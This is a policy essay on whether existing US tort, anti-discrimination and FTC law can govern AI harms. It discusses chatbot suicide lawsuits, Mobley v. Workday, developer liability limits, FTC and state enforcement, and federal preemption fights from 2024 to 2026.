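In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with the company's chatbots. She also sued Google, which had ties to the company. Her claims included negligence and product liability. The product liability claim raised the old question of whether that law covers ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a mushroom guide after readers relied on the guide and became critically ill, reasoning that the book was a product but the ideas in it were not.

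Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to verify ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

Both rulings were provisional, because on a motion to dismiss a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Garcia had not yet had to prove that the app's design caused her son's death. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with her and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. A settlement can compensate a family and push a company to change its product, but no jury considered causation here and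 no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to reject.

Causation is also central to *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and reached the market after rushed safety testing. OpenAI answered that he had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, that he had violated its terms of use and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if all of this is true, the Raines could still win, because an injury can have more than one legal cause. The court seems not to have ruled on these questions by December 2026.

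Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law had helped file a dozen complaints in California, many of which the courts had combined in one proceeding, before it filed four more in October 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week, mainly for advertising its products as safe when they allegedly were not. Iowa added a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. That claim could show whether older law covers harm that occurs before release.

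Causation becomes harder to prove when a chatbot's user injures someone else. A woman is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts generally accept that defense, tort law won't fill the gap that SB 1047 was meant to close.

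### Mobley v. Workday

A hiring case provides the strongest judicial support for relying on existing law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and says he received only rejections. One arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday answered that it was a software vendor, not an employer, and that the federal anti-discrimination statutes did not cover it.

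In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that Workday could be covered by anti-discrimination statutes as an agent of its customers. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers let its tools reject applicants for them. Lin gave the example of a vendor that secretly programs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they wouldn't know about it, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor was. She saw "no need to wait for a legislative fix," since Congress had already covered agents.

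Under the ruling, a company that sells an ordinary spreadsheet is not an agent merely because an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out older applicants. Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. Mobley's remaining federal claims therefore rested on disparate impact. Private plaintiffs can still bring such claims despite a 2025 executive order against federal enforcement of disparate-impact liability.

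In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. Mobley had to clear only a "low bar," according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained that employers typically ask the court to reverse such a decision after the two sides exchange evidence, and that the court then looks more closely. The group could be very large, as court filings cited in Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) put the number of applications rejected through Workday's tools at about 1.1 billion.

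Workday kept losing on coverage in 2026. Lin held in March that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, as HR Dive reported. In June she ruled that California's civil rights law could apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters there. In July she refused to let the company appeal her age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. But no court has found that the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does, saying its tools consider only job qualifications.

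Workday had tested its software for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the data. A magistrate judge refused in May 2026 because Workday's lawyers had curated the data, which meant attorney-client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). More than three years into the suit, the plaintiffs could not see the most obvious evidence of whether the tool was fair, though they may still prove their case from other records.

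A rule that applies before harm occurs could help with this problem. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. Lyons opposes that law because it discourages companies from using AI that might be less biased than human recruiters. That may be a drawback, but an applicant in New York can read some evidence of bias before suing, while Mobley had to infer it from his own rejections.

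### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

Workday is a large company and could probably pay a substantial judgment, but a big enough disaster would leave even a large AI developer unable to pay the damages it owed.

A hypothetical developer with $10 billion in assets plans to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in harm. A $1 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. This would reduce the expected harm to society by $2.5 billion (0.5 percent of $500 billion), well above the precaution's cost. But the developer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $50 million (0.5 percent of $10 billion). It therefore has no financial reason to spend the $1 billion, even if a court would certainly hold it liable for all the harm.

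A developer in this example would need $200 billion in assets before liability alone made the precaution worth buying. A few of the largest technology companies have that much. The problem is therefore worse for smaller developers, the group a16z most wants to protect from regulation.

In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a report for the research organization RAND, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that developers already face considerable liability for such disasters if they fail to take adequate care, and that following the industry's best safety practices could reduce that liability. They also found much uncertainty about how courts would apply the law, and thought legislators might want to clarify it. This supports the claim that tort law covers large disasters. But clearer rules would not change the incentive in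 the example, where the developer already knows it would be liable.

To change the incentive, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages in smaller accidents to reflect the much larger disaster that the same conduct risked. Suppose the invented model also has a 50 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident, and the precaution would halve that chance too. The developer could not pay $490 billion of the damages from the large disaster, which at a 1 percent chance amounts to $4.9 billion in expected unpaid damages. If a court added $9.8 billion in punitive damages to the smaller accident, the 50 percent chance of paying them would add the same $4.9 billion to the developer's expected liability. The precaution would then save the developer about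 $2.5 billion on average, so it would spend the $1 billion.

This depends on smaller accidents being fairly likely. If the chance were only 10 percent, the award would have to be $49 billion, which the developer couldn't pay either. Weil's proposal would also require a change in the law, because courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Judges could drop that requirement themselves in some states, but a statute would be a surer route. Either way, the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the example is 98 times the compensation.

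Weil also favors strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI because he considers these activities abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. Courts could adopt that rule without legislation. Victims would not have to prove negligence, but a company with $10 billion still could not pay $500 billion in damages.

Insurance could supply more of the money, and an insurer would have reason to inspect the developer's safety work before setting a price. Thierer counted on this effect when he listed insurance among existing remedies. But a company has little reason to buy coverage for losses it would never have to pay, so Weil wants lawmakers to require insurance, which would take a new statute. Even required coverage might fall short. Congress requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide roughly $16 billion for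 an accident, about 3 percent of the damage in the example.

Investors can press a developer to be careful without any new law. But shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, so as owners of the developer they have the same $50 million interest in the precaution. A pension fund with shares across the economy could lose more, because the disaster would also damage the other companies it invests in. It could press the developer to be careful if it learned of the danger and held enough votes to influence the company.

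## Who enforces existing law, and the fight over state AI laws (2025 to 2026)

A law deters a company only if someone is likely to enforce it. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and injured people can all bring cases, but they can't easily replace one another. An agency can demand a company's records during an investigation, while a private plaintiff usually has to sue first. Because only the FTC can enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act, state law is the main protection left if the agency stops pursuing some kind of deception.

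Two of the four agencies that had promised in 2023 to apply existing law to AI retreated soon after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) took its AI guidance off its website that month. In May the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew 67 guidance documents, including one warning lenders that they must explain credit denials even when they use complex models. Lenders still have that duty because it comes from a statute, but they had less reason to expect the CFPB to check.

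### The disparate-impact order

In an April 2025 executive order, Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and told the attorney general to start repealing regulations based on it. He argued that such liability pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits.

A president can direct agencies but can't amend a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991, and the Court recognized such claims under the age discrimination law in 2005 and the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Derek Mobley could therefore continue suing Workday. Borrowers' legal protection is less secure because the Court has never decided whether the federal law on lending discrimination allows disparate-impact claims, and the CFPB moved in November 2025 to remove such claims from its lending regulation.

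The order also led the EEOC to decide that, by the end of September 2025, it would close workers' charges that rested only on disparate impact, leaving the workers to sue on their own. If a hiring tool screened 10,000 applicants and rejected those over 40 twice as often as the rest, an EEOC investigator could ask for all 10,000 results, but a rejected applicant would see only their own. Few job seekers have as many rejections to use as evidence as Mobley did.

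### The FTC's reversal on Rytr

The FTC announced five AI cases in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer, and agreed to pay $193,000. Three other cases involved businesses that allegedly took people's money with false promises of income from AI-powered online stores. These were familiar kinds of deception, and commissioners of both parties supported the cases.

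The commissioners split on the fifth case, against Rytr, which sold a writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. The FTC's order barred Rytr from offering a review-writing service. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, dissented. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson argued an unfairness case requires proof of substantial injury, and that the FTC was punishing a developer for what third parties might do with a multipurpose tool. Perault draws the same distinction between use and development.

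Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That December the FTC reopened the Rytr order and set it aside, after Trump had told the agency in his AI Action Plan to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. Congress had not amended Section 5, but a company planning a similar product could have concluded in 2024 that the law prohibited it and in 2026 that it was legal.

False claims about a company's own product remained a safer target for enforcement. Under Ferguson, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, although it was only 53 percent accurate when tested on general content.

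### What the states did

State attorneys general also applied general laws to AI. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarizing patient records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. Texas alleged under its consumer protection law that the figure was probably wrong. The company denied wrongdoing, paid no penalty and agreed to disclose more about the tool's accuracy.

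Massachusetts went further in July 2025, when the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had not tested the model for unequal effects. Earnest also denied wrongdoing but agreed to adopt testing and oversight procedures. The agreement came three months after Trump's order, which doesn't bind states. In December, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules under its own civil rights law.

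These cases support the claim that existing law can apply to AI. The Earnest settlement also shows that enforcers may want companies to test models before they do harm. But a settlement imposes that duty on only one lender, after the fact. Its competitors can treat the settlement as a warning, but they aren't bound by it.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a much broader use of Section 5. Under its draft statement on the "suppression of accuracy," an AI company may be deceiving customers if it designs a system to pursue ideological or other goals that they don't expect and doesn't tell them. According to the law firm Covington's summary in Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the FTC reasons that companies explicitly or implicitly promise accurate, objective and useful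 answers, and that secretly steering answers toward other goals breaks that promise. Ordinary errors caused by the technology's limits generally don't count as deception, and a company can protect itself with a prominent disclosure, but not one buried in its terms of service.

This theory relies on deception, not unfairness, so it avoids the limit on speculative harm that Thierer had praised. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, notes that the FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was deceived, only that a material claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers.

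Thierer still objected. He and his R Street colleague Spence Purnell wrote that Section 5 is "not a blank check for algorithmic speech-policing." In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, Purnell and Thierer (2026) argued that the First Amendment protects a developer's choice to give a chatbot a point of view, as it does for a video game. They said that officials enforcing the policy would have to judge whether a model's outputs matched its stated ideology, and that future administrations would use the same power against views they disliked.

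Their argument goes too far if it means that a chatbot's slant can never be deceptive. A company that advertises a neutral shopping assistant while secretly instructing it to favor a sponsor's products has misled its customers, and the instruction would prove it. Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, took a more moderate view in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). He said that parts of the proposal rest on sound Section 5 principles, but others depart significantly from them.

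The harder cases involve no specific false claim. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) points out that developers have to choose how a model behaves, so there is no unaltered version to measure distortion against. The three groups also quote the draft's disapproval of "so-called 'equity'" as evidence that the FTC had picked a political side. Keith Fentonmiller recalls in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the agency refused in 2004 to treat Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" as false advertising, because it would have had to evaluate the news itself.

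The proposal might even weaken another existing law, the Fair Housing Act. A tenant-screening vendor might adjust its model to remove an unjustified racial disparity, which would help its customers comply with the Act. If the FTC regards that adjustment as a departure from accuracy, the vendor also has to worry about Section 5. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* raises this concern and disputes the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate.

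The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even a final statement would only state how the agency interprets Section 5, and courts could disagree. But a company facing an investigation might still change its model.

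Dickinson praised general laws because judges can adapt them to new technology, but officials can adapt them too. Within two years, the FTC used, abandoned and then tried to expand its power over AI under a provision that Congress had not changed. A detailed AI statute wouldn't remove this discretion, since an agency can leave any law unenforced, but it would give companies and courts a clearer idea of what the agency may demand.

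### Colorado and the limits of an executive order

The FTC's proposal was also part of a campaign against state AI laws. Colorado passed the most ambitious of these, its AI Act, in 2024. The act required companies that made or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination." The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes the original rules as "already repealed" when the FTC criticized them. But the agency also objected to the revised act, which, according to Covington, can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their systems.

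Judge Lin had let a similar claim against Workday proceed under decades-old federal statutes. Part of what the FTC disliked in Colorado's law may therefore survive any attack on AI-specific rules.

The FTC argued that Section 5 preempts a state law that makes companies deceive consumers. According to a passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), steering a model may be deceptive even when a company does it to comply with state law. But the FTC also says disclosure can prevent the deception. If a company can obey Colorado's law and tell its customers that it is doing so, it can comply with both laws, and the case for preemption is much weaker.

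Trump had ordered the FTC to address the subject in December 2025. The same executive order created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states, but it could not cancel those laws. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right that a president acting alone cannot erase them. An agency can sometimes displace state law through a binding rule if Congress has given it the power, but a policy statement is not such a rule.

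### What the preemption proposals would spare

Congress could preempt state AI laws. Whether that would also weaken tort law and state consumer protection law would depend on the wording.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would happen to general state law |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | State regulation of AI for ten years | Survives if it treats AI like other systems with comparable functions; criminal laws survive |
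| Senate compromise, June 2025 | State AI regulation for five years, in states that take certain broadband funds | Survives unless it puts an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |
| White House framework, March 2026 | State AI laws that impose undue burdens, and state regulation of AI development | Fraud, consumer and child protection laws survive, but states could not penalize developers for other people's crimes |
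| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | State laws targeting the development of AI models, for three years | Probably survives, since it doesn't target AI |

The House passed its moratorium as part of a budget bill. A Senate compromise collapsed within days, and senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The compromise's "undue burden" test would have given developers an argument against almost any expensive judgment. The House version posed less risk to general law, though a court might have struggled to identify an ordinary product comparable to a companion chatbot. Supporters tried to add a moratorium to the annual defense bill late in 2025 and failed.

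The White House framework protects ordinary fraud law but could limit suits like the one over the Florida State University shooting, in which the plaintiff blames OpenAI for a user's crime. The effect on such suits would depend largely on whether Congress counted private damages as a state penalty.

The Great American AI Act, drafted by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create federal rules specific to AI in exchange for preempting state laws. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The legal research group LawAI adds that the draft provides for incident reporting and independent verification, overseen by a federal AI center with $100 million a year. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state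 laws* (2026) still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

A clause preserving tort law may not stop federal law from preempting some tort suits. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a suit against Honda over a car without an airbag, although the federal auto safety statute expressly preserved common-law liability. Regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices, and the Court held that a verdict requiring airbags would conflict with that policy. An AI developer could make the same argument if federal rules let it choose its own safeguards.

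None of these proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026. In mid-November, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026) that some members of the next Congress wanted heavy regulation but would have to overcome a likely veto.

### Cato's position

In a 2023 post, Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy scholar at the Cato Institute, recommended checking what current law covers before writing anything new, because it probably already dealt with much discrimination and fraud. But she also recommended preemption, which she compared to state laws that stop cities from banning Airbnb but let them keep their rules on noise and trash.

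In March 2026 the Cato Institute welcomed the White House framework, repeated that there is no AI exception to existing law, and noted that states could still prosecute fraud and protect consumers. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) reaffirmed her 2023 principles and welcomed the Obernolte-Trahan draft as a sign that Congress was taking up its proper role, but did not endorse the details. By October the emphasis had shifted, and Londoño (2026) wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* that a federal framework "must be a unifying, preemptive statute."

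The positions are consistent as long as preemption removes only AI-specific state laws. If general law already covers a harm, an extra state AI rule may add cost without much protection, and fifty different rules add more cost. The positions conflict where general law has a gap. A state could still ban insurers from discriminating through other data by any method, but a ban that covered only AI might be preempted. Cato's support for federal legislation also doesn't fit a strict claim that no new law is needed, though Huddleston had never made that claim.

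Copyright is the clearest exception. The White House wanted to let courts decide whether training AI on copyrighted work is lawful. In its March post, Cato called this approach flawed and asked Congress to declare training a fair use, arguing that startups would suffer while they waited for the courts. Cato wanted a new statute for AI because existing law was too uncertain. Supporters of safety legislation make the same argument about tort law.

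Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, had offered a version closer to the original argument. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a bill he drafted, combined a three-year national "learning period" with transparency duties for the most advanced systems and provisions to "clarify and reinforce the common law." If lawsuits are to replace state AI rules, it makes sense to strengthen the law those lawsuits rely on.

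### Teachout's case for existing law

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, used the existing-law argument against AI companies in September 2026. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she wrote that the companies were warning of catastrophe while asking for special treatment: a moratorium on state laws, a federal agency to license large models and immunity from antitrust law. She instead wanted stronger tort, consumer protection and criminal law, more power for whistleblowers and private plaintiffs, and additional safety laws.

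The companies' statements support parts of Teachout's account, but they do not show that the companies share one program. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI bills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium three months later, and the company endorsed California's SB 53. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, then told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In June 2026 OpenAI released a blueprint for federal rules, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) describes as a proposal for governing the most capable systems. Teachout also says that the three demands amount to escaping tort law, but none of them would necessarily do that. The closest match is a proposal to cap damages, which came from a16z, an investor.

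Ferguson confirmed the antitrust request and shared Teachout's suspicion of it. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted safety rules while seeking exemptions so they could agree to limit AI development. Teachout is right that competitors don't need immunity to share safety information, but they may need it to agree to slow down, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to restrict output together. Existing law may therefore hinder a safety measure, although an exemption could also help the largest companies shut out rivals.

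She also expects investors to enforce caution. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose its serious risks, and she argues that investors won't fund a product that might destroy civilization. But OpenAI and Anthropic have raised tens of billions of dollars while warning publicly about such risks. Shareholders would also still have limited liability even if companies disclosed every risk.

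Her argument for many enforcers is stronger. If companies capture a single federal regulator, or an election changes its priorities, state attorneys general and injured people can still sue. Massachusetts did so after the federal government turned against disparate impact. But states can also abuse broad laws, each in its own way. Thierer fears this from a patchwork of AI statutes, and general consumer protection law carries some of the same risk.
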